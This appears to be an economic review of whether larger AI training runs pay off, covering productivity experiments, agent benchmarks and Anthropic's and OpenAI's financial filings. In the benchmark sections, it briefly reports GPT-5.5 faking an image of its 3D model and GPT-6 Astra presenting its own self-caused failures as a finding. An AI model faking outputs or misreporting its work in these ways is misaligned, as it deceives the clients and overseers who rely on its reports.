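The last row uses the total pay of the three American occupation groups that do most language work. Language models are closer to this case than to a vision system built for one factory, since a single training run can improve performance on thousands of tasks. It could be worth spending $100 billion on an improvement that no single employer would pay for. But even with a market that large, people should still do some of the work in this example.

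If the 11% applied to language work, American employers would save about $275 billion a year in the three groups, less than the $440 billion that would repay a $100 billion project in the earlier example. Shared language models should do considerably better than 11%, but nobody has made the same estimate for them.

Li and colleagues argue that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement in the long run, not just a stage on the way to full automation. Whether this holds depends on how quickly costs fall. If the computation needed for a given result keeps falling by a factor of three each year, a step that costs a hundred times too much today will be affordable in a little over four years. Work that people keep because the last gains are expensive may therefore not stay with them for long, though work they keep for other reasons, such as legal responsibility, could last longer.

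### When AI helps to pay for better AI

A more capable model can also make the next one cheaper to develop. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out when this feedback would be strong enough for AI progress to keep speeding up without more people or chips.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. By their rough estimates, 1% more research effort eventually makes algorithms 1% more efficient, which adds 0.065 points to the index. To keep the cycle going, those 0.065 points have to produce another 1% of research effort, so each full point has to make research about 15% more productive.

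The actual figure seems to be lower. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers said AI made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, when studies had not clearly found any benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated the gain, but that the return per point has been rising.

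Capability can also feed back through money, because a better model brings in more revenue to pay for the chips and data that lead to a still better one. This can happen in a whole economy or in a single company, and Cunningham and colleagues say it is plainly happening in companies already. They give a formula for this version but do not estimate it.

A rough estimate assumes that computing makes up two-thirds of research spending and that each 1% added to the budget buys 1% more computing. Capability growth would then sustain itself if each index point raised a developer's budget by about 4%, or by about 9% if AI gave no help with research. Over the 16 points between the two Claude models, these rates would multiply the budget by 1.9 and 4.4. OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their computing budgets three- or fourfold a year, so the loop in which better models lead to larger budgets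 may already be strong enough to sustain capability growth at the leading companies.

But budgets and capability could rise together without one causing the other. Cunningham and colleagues note that most of the money developers spend comes from investors acting on their expectations. Investors may put in more money because they expect a breakthrough, or because a developer's rival has just raised a large sum.

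A loop that works for one company could fail for the industry as a whole, because a developer can multiply its budget only while that budget is small compared with the economy. Once AI takes several percent of national output, spending on it can't keep growing much faster than output, and so far AI has had little measurable effect on output. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported no effect from AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

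### When rivals push each other to overspend

Kuhle (2026), in *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race in the Education of Humans*, gives a reason why companies might invest too much. The paper is mostly about people who study harder and harder to stay ahead of one another, but Kuhle applies the same model to companies that train chatbots.

Part of a company's income comes from what its product can do, and the rest from being better than its rivals. When a company decides how much to invest, it takes its rivals' quality as given and expects both parts of its income to grow. If they all invest, nobody gets ahead, and the expected return from being better than rivals disappears.

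Suppose half of the return comes from beating rivals, and a company's income rises 0.5% for each 1% it adds to its investment while its rivals' investment stays the same. In Kuhle's equations, the companies then invest about 2.5 times as much as would maximize their joint profit. If income rises by 1% or more for each 1% of extra investment, every company invests as much as it can borrow.

Kuhle sees signs of this extreme case in the plans of five American technology companies to invest about $700 billion in 2026. Google, for example, had a cash flow of $165 billion in 2025 and planned to invest $185 billion in 2026, which put it under pressure to borrow. This evidence is weak because companies also borrow when they have good projects, and much of the money buys computing for paying customers rather than for a contest over the best model. Kuhle's calibration uses American household incomes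 and IQ scores, so it does not estimate the strength of the effect in AI.

AI developers could spend more than is best for them as a group and still spend less than is best for society, as Britain's railway investors arguably did in the 1840s. The first is overinvestment in Kuhle's sense, which leaves out the developers' customers. The second is underinvestment in Potlogea and Ho's sense, since the planner in GATE takes everyone into account.

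### What separates the answers

Kuhle assumes that income rises exponentially with skill, while Hao and Merrill assume diminishing returns to quality. These assumptions are closer than they look, because the two papers measure quality on different scales. The models are easier to compare by how much revenue rises when a company spends 1% more on training. Revenue rises by about 0.3% in Hao and Merrill's most generous case and by 1% or more in Kuhle's extreme case. In both models, this ratio is also the fraction of revenue that a profit-maximising company spends on training, so the company spends 30% of its revenue in Hao and Merrill's case and everything it can raise in Kuhle's.

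Competition can lead companies to spend more on training than is best for them collectively. Suppose that when every company spends 1% more on training, the industry's revenue rises 0.3%, but when only one company does so, its own revenue rises 0.6%, with half of the gain coming from rivals' customers. Each company will then spend 60% of its revenue on training, although 30% would be best for all of them.

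Each model's result rests mainly on one assumption, and there are data that could test it:

| Model | Result | Assumption that matters most | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GATE* | Society should invest about a quarter of world output | Enough computing can automate every task | The share of tasks that AI takes over with each tenfold increase in training compute |
| Hao and Merrill | Training cost grows less than quadratically with chip efficiency, and falls with it when data runs out | Willingness to pay rises no faster than quality | Prices and sales before and after a better model comes out |
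| Li and colleagues | Firms should often automate only part of a task | Accuracy becomes expensive faster than it saves labour | Cost, accuracy and checking time for the same language tasks with models of different quality |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Progress could sustain itself above a threshold | Each gain in capability makes research or fundraising easier by a steady percentage | Trials that give researchers better and worse models, and the terms developers get from investors after a release |
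| Kuhle | Rivals invest more than is good for them jointly | Much of the income comes from being ahead | The share of a new model's customers who switched from a rival |

GATE is the hardest model to test. In it, automation barely starts until computing passes a threshold, so slow automation today does not rule out rapid automation later. The model also produces no wages, prices or interest rates to compare with real ones. Developers have the sales records needed to test Hao and Merrill's assumption and Kuhle's, but rarely publish them.

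Prices give some indirect evidence of how much customers value quality. The best models are about eight months ahead of open-weight ones, which at recent rates of progress corresponds to a gain in quality of about 30% in Hao and Merrill's formula. Customers pay twenty times as much for the better models, far more than even a γ of −1 would imply. However, anyone can offer an open-weight model, so competition drives its price down towards the cost of running it, however much customers would be willing to pay. The price gap is therefore better evidence that being ahead is profitable than that customers value quality so highly. It also gives each developer a strong reason to keep spending, even if the industry as a whole would earn more by slowing down.

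## Experiments and workplace studies on language tasks

Whether a training run ten times larger than the last is worth its price depends partly on how much more work people can do with the new model than with the old one. Most experiments compare workers who have AI with workers who don't, which measures the value of having AI at all. Ali Merali, an economist at Yale, has run two experiments that directly measure the difference between models.

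### Thirteen models and 300 translators

In the first experiment, from *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) recruited 300 professional translators through two freelancing websites. Each translated six short texts from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic, for a total of 1,800 tasks. They translated the first text without help, to measure their skill. For the other five, Merali randomly assigned each translator to one of 13 language models or to a control group without AI. Three experienced translators graded the work on a seven-point scale. Participants earned $10 for the full set and a $2 bonus for each translation with an average grade of six or more.

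Translators with any of the models took 414 seconds per text on average, compared with 601 seconds for those without, a saving of 31%. Models trained with more computation helped more. For each tenfold increase in training compute:

- Translators finished 12.3% faster.
- Their grades rose by 0.25 points, or 0.18 standard deviations.
- Their earnings per minute, including bonuses, rose by 16.1%.

Translators who had taken longer than the median on the first text saved 21.1% of their time with each tenfold increase, while the faster half saved 4.9%.

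These estimates are imprecise. Judging by the number of observations, only about 22 translators worked without AI and about 21 used each model. The 12.3% fall in time comes from a reduction of 51 seconds per text. The fall is about 9% when Merali analyses the logarithm of time, which gives less weight to a few very slow translations. The standard error for earnings implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 29%. Earnings also depend on the size of the bonus, which Merali chose, and a real client might value a better translation at more or less than that amount.

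Larger models also tend to be newer, with better training data and methods. The analysis doesn't separate these improvements from the extra computation, so 12.3% is probably too high for computation alone.

### From translation to national output

Merali goes on to estimate that larger models could raise American productivity by 6.9% over a decade. The method comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who multiplied four numbers:

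*productivity gain = share of tasks AI can help with × labour cost saved on them × labour's share of costs × share of those tasks where using AI pays*

| | Acemoglu | Merali |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can help with | 19.9% | 19.9% |
| Labour cost saved | 27% | 61.2% |
| Labour's share of costs | 57% | 57% |
| Tasks where using AI pays | 23% | 100% |
| Productivity gain | 0.7% | 6.9% |

Acemoglu's 27% is the average of two earlier studies. One followed call-centre workers on the job and found a 14% gain from a model trained with about 10²³ FLOP. The other, an online experiment on professional writing, found a 40% gain from ChatGPT, which was trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP. In the translation data, a model trained with 10²³ FLOP gives 54.9% of the benefit of the largest model tested, and one trained with 10²⁴ FLOP gives 72.8%. Merali divides the two studies' gains by these fractions to estimate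 that they would have found gains of 25.5% and 54.9% with the best models of 2024. Extending the trend to a model trained with 10³⁰ FLOP, which Merali expects by 2030, raises the average to 61.2%.

Most of the tenfold difference from Acemoglu's estimate comes from raising the last factor from 23% to 100%, which multiplies the result by 4.3. The larger labour savings found in the experiment multiply it by 2.3. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, which often needs cameras and other equipment. Merali justifies the 100% by arguing that language models are so cheap to run that using them pays wherever they help, and reports that all the AI assistance in the experiment cost less than a dollar. That seems right for the cost of inference, but an employer also has to connect the model to its systems and train its staff. If the 23% applied to language work, the productivity gain would be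 1.6%.

The forecast also extrapolates far beyond its data. The 13 models span just over two orders of magnitude of compute, and the 2030 model would use about five orders of magnitude more than the largest of them. That is about 2,000 times as much computation as Grok 4 needed. If computation per dollar improves 49% a year from Grok 4's level, such a run would cost about $130 billion in 2030. The forecast assumes that someone will pay for it, so it isn't independent evidence that the money will be available. With the 2024 models alone, the same calculation gives 4.6%.

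Merali also assumes that other kinds of work benefit from larger models in the same proportion as translation, and considers this assumption cautious. A second experiment found smaller benefits in other occupations.

### Consultants, analysts and managers

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to one of 13 models or to a control group. The tasks took 26 minutes on average and included evaluating supplier contracts, running statistical tests and preparing slides. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work and $30 if an expert graded it at least five out of seven.

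Access to any model raised basic earnings per minute by 81% and the average grade from 3.3 to 3.9. Most of the benefit came from analysis and writing. On multi-step tasks in other software, such as making a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. However, participants had a simple chatbot with few tools, while today's agents can operate such software themselves.

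A tenfold increase in training compute cut task time by about 6%, half as much as in translation. This estimate is uncertain, since its p-value of 0.31 implies a 95% range from about 16% faster to 6% slower. The effect of the model's release date was clearer, with each year of progress cutting task time by 8% (p = 0.04). Merali attributes 56% of this yearly gain to computation and 44% to better methods. But the split comes from two separate regressions on models whose compute grew about sixfold a year, and it depends on the less precise one. A developer therefore can't use the split to tell how much it would gain just by buying more chips.

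The paper's estimate that AI could raise American productivity by about 20% over a decade seems to contain an error. Acemoglu's method uses the percentage saved in labour costs, which can't exceed 100%, but the paper uses a 175% increase in output per hour. Someone who produces 2.75 times as much per hour needs 64% less time for the same work. Using 64% instead lowers the estimate to 7.2%, close to the 2024 estimate.

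Results on quality may matter more to developers than results on speed. Merali also had the models do the analytical tasks alone. The models' grades rose by about half a point with each tenfold increase in compute, and the best models averaged more than six out of seven, compared with 3.5 for people working without AI. Yet people who used the models averaged about 4.35 whichever model they used, because they improved the weak models' drafts and made the best models' drafts worse. They had a reason to keep good drafts, since a grade of five would have doubled their pay, so they probably did not recognise how good the drafts were.

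If workers behave like this elsewhere, a developer can't charge an employer much for a better model as long as the employer's staff rewrite the output. The developer would have to recover the cost of a larger training run mostly from work that people hand over to the model entirely.

### Models working alone

MIT researchers collected more than 17,000 human evaluations of AI output on text tasks, counting an output as "minimally sufficient" if it needed no edits. The pass rate rose from about 50% in mid-2024 to nearly 65% a year later, according to AI CERTs' *MIT AI Study Signals Predictable Workplace Automation*. Fortune's *MIT finds AI mostly produces minimally sufficient work* (2026) reports that models did worse on legal and IT work than on the text-based parts of construction and maintenance jobs. Lawyers and programmers do far more text work than builders, so the pass rate would probably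 be lower if it gave more weight to the tasks employers spend the most on.

Even if most outputs pass, an employer has to check them all because it doesn't know in advance which ones will fail. Suppose again that checking takes 30% as long as doing the task, and that an employee redoes every failed task from scratch. A 50% pass rate then saves 20% of the labour, and a 65% pass rate saves 35%. Below a pass rate of 30%, using AI saves no labour.

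AI agents are still below that level on longer projects. The Remote Labor Index, developed by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests agents on freelance projects that clients had already paid people to do. According to the Chinese news site iFeng, its 240 projects are worth just over $144,000 in total and took people a median of 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a client would accept the agent's version.

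When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Better models account for only part of this increase, because the testers also improved the software around them, for example by adding a second agent that criticises each draft as a demanding client would.

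The share of projects an agent completes can overstate the share of their value it earns. According to Scale AI, the best agent at launch earned $1,720, or about 1.2% of the total. Failed attempts also raise the cost of each success. The testers allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 per project, and 15.8% of attempts succeeded. That is up to $950 per accepted project before anyone checks the work, while the average project paid about $600. The real figure is lower because many attempts cost less than the limit, and a client who could guess which projects suited AI would waste less money.

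AI can't yet do the checking reliably either. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that put GPT-5.5's success rate at almost three times the figure from human evaluators. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of its 3D model, and a judge would have had to open the model to notice the fake. Much of the index consists of architecture, animation and audio projects, so it is only indirect evidence about language work.

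Epoch AI's tests on its own work come closer to language tasks. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks in five areas, including short research reports, data tools and research design. Epoch AI gave each model about as much background information as a new employee would have, its own workspace and one attempt. The highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) count a 65% score as a failed task because a manager would reject or revise the work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was studying.

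A second round in November tested six newer models. Hong (2026) found that none met the standard for employees, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). So a developer could raise its benchmark scores with a larger training run and still not have a model that can replace an employee.

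The value of better models may rise in jumps, as a model becomes good enough at a task to meet an employer's standard. Before the October round, Epoch AI removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and the institute now partly automates that step. Results from one employer on 11 tasks can't show how close other work is to this point. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* finds that its list of 29 benchmarks covers only 208 of 923 American occupations, even when an occupation counts as covered if just one of its tasks has five test questions. In office and administrative support, the benchmarks cover 21 of 51 occupations.

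### What firms report

Firms report much smaller gains than researchers measure in experiments. In a survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten executives reported no effect from AI on productivity or employment over three years.

The two kinds of evidence are compatible. If AI saves 31% of the time on a fifth of a firm's work, and half the staff use it, the firm saves about 3% of its labour. An executive could easily miss that among changes in sales, prices and staffing. Employees may also spend the saved time on other things. A three-year period also includes months when employees had much weaker models.

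Executives with strong opinions about AI may be more likely to answer surveys, and few respondents measure output per hour before and after adopting a tool. Firms that adopt AI early may also be better managed than others or already growing faster, in which case comparing them with other firms would overstate AI's effect on growth. Employees can also overestimate their own gains. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that the fourfold gain Anthropic's engineers reported is too high.

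Random assignment avoids the problem of early adopters, but it also means participants don't choose whether to use AI. Merali's participants had access to a model and had practised with it, so the experiments can't show how many employers would choose to use one. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that more than half the population used AI in some countries, but that the share was probably below 10% in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. These figures can include people who ask only one question a week.

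### What a tenfold larger run could earn

The experiments allow a rough estimate of how much a developer could earn by training a model with ten times as much computation:

*extra yearly sales = wage bill × share of work done with AI × time saved × share of the saving that the seller captures*

The three American occupation groups that do most language work earn about $2.5 trillion a year. If they used AI for all their work and the larger model saved another 6% of their time, as in Merali's second experiment, the time saved would be worth $150 billion a year in wages. A seller that captured a fifth of that value would gain $30 billion a year in sales, enough to repay an investment of about $34 billion on the break-even terms used earlier (a 15% return, three years of sales and a 50% gross margin).

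| Time saved | Share of work done with AI | Wages saved each year | Extra sales each year | Investment repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | All | $150 billion | $30 billion | $34 billion |
| 12.3% | All | $308 billion | $62 billion | $70 billion |
| 6% | A quarter | $38 billion | $7.5 billion | $9 billion |
| 12.3% | A quarter | $77 billion | $15 billion | $18 billion |

A final training run now costs about $500 million, so one with ten times the computation would cost about $5 billion at today's chip prices. The benefits in every row of the table would cover that. But at OpenAI in 2024, final runs took only about a tenth of research compute. At that ratio, the whole project would cost $50 billion, and only the benefits in the second row would cover it. Another tenfold increase in computation would save a similar percentage of time but cost ten times as much. On this evidence, a $5 billion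 run could be a reasonable investment, but a $50 billion run, as part of a $500 billion project, would need much larger benefits than Merali measured.

Those larger benefits could come from models that work alone. In the earlier example with checking, the rise in the MIT pass rate from 50% to 65% saved a further 15% of the labour, more than either of Merali's figures for a tenfold increase in compute. That gain took one year and came from better methods as well as larger training runs, so it isn't a direct estimate of the return to compute. But it suggests the table is too pessimistic for tasks where AI is close to meeting an employer's standard.

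The seller's share is a guess because no participant in these experiments had to pay for the model. If competition cuts that share from a fifth to a tenth, every figure in the last two columns halves.

Customers may also not want the best model for most of their work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that many tasks are already not worth the price of Claude Fable 5.2. Their benchmark therefore leaves out industries such as government and real estate and focuses on fields where they expect the best models to be most valuable, including chip design, cybersecurity and finance. If they are right, the revenue from a very large training run would come from a few high-stakes fields, and the total wage bill for language work would be a poor guide to that revenue.

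### Work that nobody paid for before

Studies that time people on existing tasks also can't measure the value of new ones. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelancing platform Upwork, found that clients were combining tasks in new ways, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours of work. The larger budgets don't prove that AI created extra demand, since clients with big projects may be more likely to ask for AI. OpenAI and Upwork also benefit if people believe that AI creates work for freelancers.

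Still, some of these projects probably would not have existed without AI, and the calculation above leaves out what developers earn from them.

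## What AI developers earn and spend

AI developers' revenue includes everything customers pay for, even work that nobody was previously paid to do. Comparing this revenue with the developers' costs is the most direct test of whether training pays. Until 2026, outsiders relied mostly on leaks for these figures. Anthropic then decided to sell shares to the public, which in the United States requires publishing a prospectus that contains the company's accounts. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October and amended it a week later to add third-quarter results.

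### Anthropic's revenue and costs

Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year, from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). Its largest expense is computing (Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026). Computing and infrastructure cost $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026) and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone (You, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*).

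| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure | about $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | nearly $10 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of computing | about $1.40 | $2.08 | about $1.70 |
| Operating profit or loss | –$1.7 billion | $1.0 billion | –$0.6 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | –13% | 19% | 15% |

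The adjusted margin leaves out pay in shares and charitable donations that use no cash.

At the end of 2025, Anthropic earned less than 70 cents of revenue for each dollar it spent on computing, as Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. By the second quarter of 2026, it earned more than two dollars. The figure then fell in the third quarter, when Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of computing at short notice, at much higher prices than in its multi-year contracts. If the same capacity had cost 15% less under long-term contracts, Anthropic would have made a small operating profit instead of a loss. Anthropic also recorded a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations, and price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

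Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, or 57% of its operating costs, according to the trade magazine R&D World. Its other costs, for serving customers and running the company, were about $7.2 billion. Revenue of $16.3 billion covered those other costs and left $9.0 billion, enough to pay for 93% of the research and development.

Research took up an estimated 60%, roughly, of Anthropic's cloud bill in 2025. The bill was reportedly just over 40% of OpenAI's $16 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and Epoch AI separately estimates that Anthropic's research compute cost $4.1 billion. Research's share has probably fallen since, because sales have grown so quickly. If it was between 30% and 50% in the first half of 2026, inference cost $4.5–6.3 billion and the gross margin was at most 62–73%, since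 there are other direct costs. The earlier break-even example assumed a 50% gross margin, which now looks slightly pessimistic for Anthropic.

Anthropic's cash position is better than its operating results. In the first half of 2026, its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used, partly because paying employees in shares uses no cash. It spent only $482 million on equipment and other long-lived assets because it rents nearly all its computing. Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. If so, it has used only about $10 billion of investors' money to develop all its models so far, and customers have paid for the rest.

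By the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion available, including a credit line. Its share sale in November raised another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

### Why the net loss was $80 billion

Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, one of the largest half-year losses any company has recorded. Most of it, $72.4 billion, came from revaluing convertible notes, as Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*.

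A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. If the shares become more valuable, so does the note, and a company that carries its notes at their current value must record the increase as a loss. Suppose an investor lends $1 billion and can convert the loan into 1% of a company worth $100 billion. If the company's value rises to $900 billion, the note is worth $9 billion and the company records a loss of $8 billion, even though it has paid out no cash. When the investor converts the note, the debt disappears and the other shareholders own a smaller part of the company.

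The loss was large because investors had become much more optimistic about Anthropic. The operating loss for the same six months, $693 million, is a much better guide to whether the business covers its costs. Investors' growing optimism also caused most of the third quarter's $23.3 billion net loss.

### How much computing Anthropic has promised to buy

Anthropic has promised to spend far more on computing than it has spent so far. Published totals range from $441 billion to $900.9 billion because they date from different times and count different contracts. The first came from a draft prospectus described in Parekh's *Anthropic’s $750 Billion Compute Bill* (2026). The latest is in the prospectus at the time of the share sale, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026).

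| Total | Date in 2026 | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $750 billion | 21 October | The draft's total, including up to $150 billion still under negotiation | Parekh |
| $542–567 billion | 26 October | $417 billion of computing that starts in 2026–27 and $125–150 billion that starts in 2028–31 | Forlini |
| $630 billion | 27 October | Seven service agreements and equipment leases | Tully |
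| $441 billion | 27 October | The 70% of the $630 billion that Anthropic cannot cancel | Tully |
| About $800 billion | 28 October | A rounded total for all compute commitments | Mowshowitz |
| $895.4 billion | 2 November | All purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing | Rijo |
| $900.9 billion | 19 November | Committed infrastructure spending at the time of the share sale | EconoTimes |

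Another figure in circulation, $518 billion, matches none of these definitions and probably covers only some of the contracts.

About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments is for contracts that it can end or that depend on conditions, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026). That leaves about $680 billion in firm commitments. Anthropic also expects $150–175 billion of computing payments that the total leaves out, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

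The payments are also spread over as long as 20 years. Anthropic expects to pay $69.8 billion in the 12 months from October 2026, and nearly half of the total by the end of 2030. The first year's bill about equals its annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion, and the company has enough money to pay it even if sales stop growing.

Anthropic's bills will be harder to cover from late 2027 to 2030, when it will owe an average of $114 billion a year if "nearly half" means about $440 billion. To earn $1.70 for each dollar of computing, as it did in the third quarter, it would need about $195 billion of revenue a year, nearly three times its current rate. Williams (2026) similarly concludes in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* that annual revenue has to grow to hundreds of billions of dollars.

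Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. It would reach $195 billion a year in less than nine months if it kept growing 47% a quarter, but at 10% a quarter it would take nearly three years, leaving a shortfall for investors to cover. Williams thinks demand for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, may be close to saturation, but a single slower quarter is weak evidence of that. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's models had also lost ground to OpenAI's around that time.

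### OpenAI's revenue and costs

OpenAI had about $13 billion of revenue in 2025 and spent about $34 billion, including $19 billion on research and development. Its other costs came to $15 billion, so it would have lost about $2 billion even with no research and development spending.

OpenAI spent about $16 billion on computing, split roughly evenly between research and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Inference would then have cost about $8 billion, leaving $5 billion of revenue to pay for sales, administration and research. Computing accounted for only about $8 billion of the research budget, and most of the other $11 billion presumably went on staff. Many of OpenAI's roughly one billion users pay nothing, so it has to recover the cost of their queries from paying customers or advertisers.

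OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. Even at its August 2026 revenue rate of just over $40 billion a year, it would earn only 80 cents per dollar of that spending, about the same as in 2025. Anthropic earned twice as much per dollar spent on computing in the third quarter.

OpenAI has also raised its projection for computing spending, from about $600 billion through 2030 to $856 billion. If the higher figure also covers the five years from 2026 to 2030, it averages $171 billion a year. OpenAI also projected that it would pay out $278 billion more cash than it took in. If that covers the same five years, customers would have to pay for at least $578 billion of the computing, or about $116 billion a year, as well as OpenAI's other costs.

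These figures are not directly comparable with Anthropic's $900.9 billion. OpenAI's figures are projections, which it can revise, whereas most of Anthropic's total consists of contracts, some of which run well beyond 2030.

### How quickly a model loses its customers

A trained model loses customers when a better one comes along, even though it doesn't wear out. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) measures how quickly this happens on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies and can switch between them by changing one line of text.

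The paper reconstructs weekly sales from February 2024 to October 2026, mostly from archived copies of the site, and estimates each version's revenue by multiplying its tokens by its listed price. It then tracks each version's share of the marketplace's total revenue, starting four weeks after launch to give buyers time to adopt it. The main results cover 62 frontier versions, defined as those in the top tenth for capability at release.

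The typical frontier model version lost half of its revenue share in 12 weeks and three-quarters in 20 weeks, and after a year it had about 4% of its original share. Newer models from rival companies took about four-fifths of the lost share, and price competition had almost no effect. Developers kept old versions available for a median of 16 months, but by then those versions earned very little. Spreading a version's cost evenly over its time on sale would therefore greatly overstate its value in the later months.

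OpenRouter data probably overstate how quickly some customers switch to new models. OpenRouter's buyers choose it because they want to be able to switch, while a large company that has tested a model and built it into its systems will move more slowly. Switching could be faster than on OpenRouter in a developer's own consumer app, because the developer usually makes a new model the default the day it is released.

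A version can lose share without losing revenue if total revenue is growing. Total revenue on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold during a typical version's first year, and the median frontier version still on sale a year later earned only 8% less than before. The largest developers' total revenue grew more slowly. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the version's revenue would have fallen by 67–78% if OpenRouter's total had grown only as fast as those developers' revenue.

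The return on a version therefore depends heavily on market growth. If a version's revenue falls at a steady rate of 67–78% a year, it earns 34 to 47 times its initial weekly revenue over its lifetime. If the market stopped growing and versions kept losing share at the same rate, they would earn only about 14 times their initial weekly revenue. However, developers would probably release fewer new models in a stagnant market, so each version would keep its customers for longer.

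### Why a model can repay its training run while the company loses money

Zhang and colleagues also compared revenue with training costs. For ten model versions, lifetime revenue at a 60% margin was between 0.1 and 28 times the cost of the final training run, with a median of 2.6. But each company's yearly research compute cost more than ten times as much as its final training runs.

Suppose a developer spends $500 million on final runs in a year, and the resulting models earn 2.6 times that amount after inference costs, or $1.3 billion. Considered alone, the runs look like excellent investments. But research compute, at ten times the cost of the runs, comes to $5 billion, so the company loses $3.7 billion before paying any staff. Its models would have to earn more than ten times the cost of their final runs to cover the research.

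A few very successful models could make up for many poor ones, so the median understates what a developer earns overall. If ten versions cost the same to train, and one earned 28 times that cost while the other nine each earned 2.6 times, they would earn about five times their cost on average. That is half of what the research compute would require.

The ratios are also imprecise, because outsiders have to estimate what the runs cost. When a developer doesn't publish its costs, Epoch AI estimates them from the amount of computation, assuming that chip utilisation in the main part of training is between 15% and 35%. That range alone changes the estimated cost by a factor of more than two. If the market stopped growing, a median version that now earns 2.6 times the cost of its training run might only just cover that cost.

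An AI company that spends more on each new model can report losses even when every model is profitable. Suppose it spends $2 billion on research and training in the first year, and the resulting model earns $4 billion after inference costs in the second. If it also spends $8 billion on the next model that year, it reports a $4 billion loss, although the first model earned twice what it cost.

Anthropic's figures fit this pattern fairly well. According to Epoch AI, its optimistic projection in December 2025 was a loss of $5.2 billion for the year on revenue of $4.5 billion, which implies total spending of about $9.7 billion. In the first half of 2026, it had $9.0 billion left after all costs except research. The comparison is rough, because the 2025 loss probably excludes stock compensation and the models on sale in 2026 also benefited from research in other years. Even so, Anthropic seems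 to have earned back its 2025 research spending in well under a year.

The weakness in this argument is that a developer can't collect the profits simply by stopping its research. If Anthropic had cut all its research in July 2026, it would have become very profitable, but only for months rather than years, because its customers would soon have started moving to newer models. At least part of the research budget is therefore an ongoing cost of keeping customers rather than an investment in growth.

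The long-term value of AI developers' spending depends on what the research produces. Zhang and colleagues distinguish a particular model version from the capability, such as better methods, that a developer carries forward into later versions. Versions lose about 96% of their value in a year, whereas the carried-forward capability loses 39–50%. Of every $100 that developers invest in versions, $75–86 only replaces the value that older versions have lost. No developer publishes how it divides its spending between the two. Final training runs take a small share of spending, which suggests that most of the money goes to capability that carries forward. If so, the spending creates more long-term value than the short life of a model implies.

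Although rivals take most of a version's revenue, Zhang and colleagues find that developers invest too little from society's point of view, whereas Kuhle argues that competition makes companies invest too much. In Zhang and colleagues' model, the revenue that a new version takes from rivals is about three-quarters as large as the benefit that customers receive without paying for it. The result depends on the assumed form of demand and on fixed prices, and the study covers only buyers on one marketplace.

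### What customers use the models for

Anthropic sells language models, so nearly all of its revenue comes from language tasks, counting programming as one. Programming accounts for half of the tokens that OpenRouter has classified by use, and a category called technology accounts for another fifth. The remaining uses include translation, trivia and role-play.

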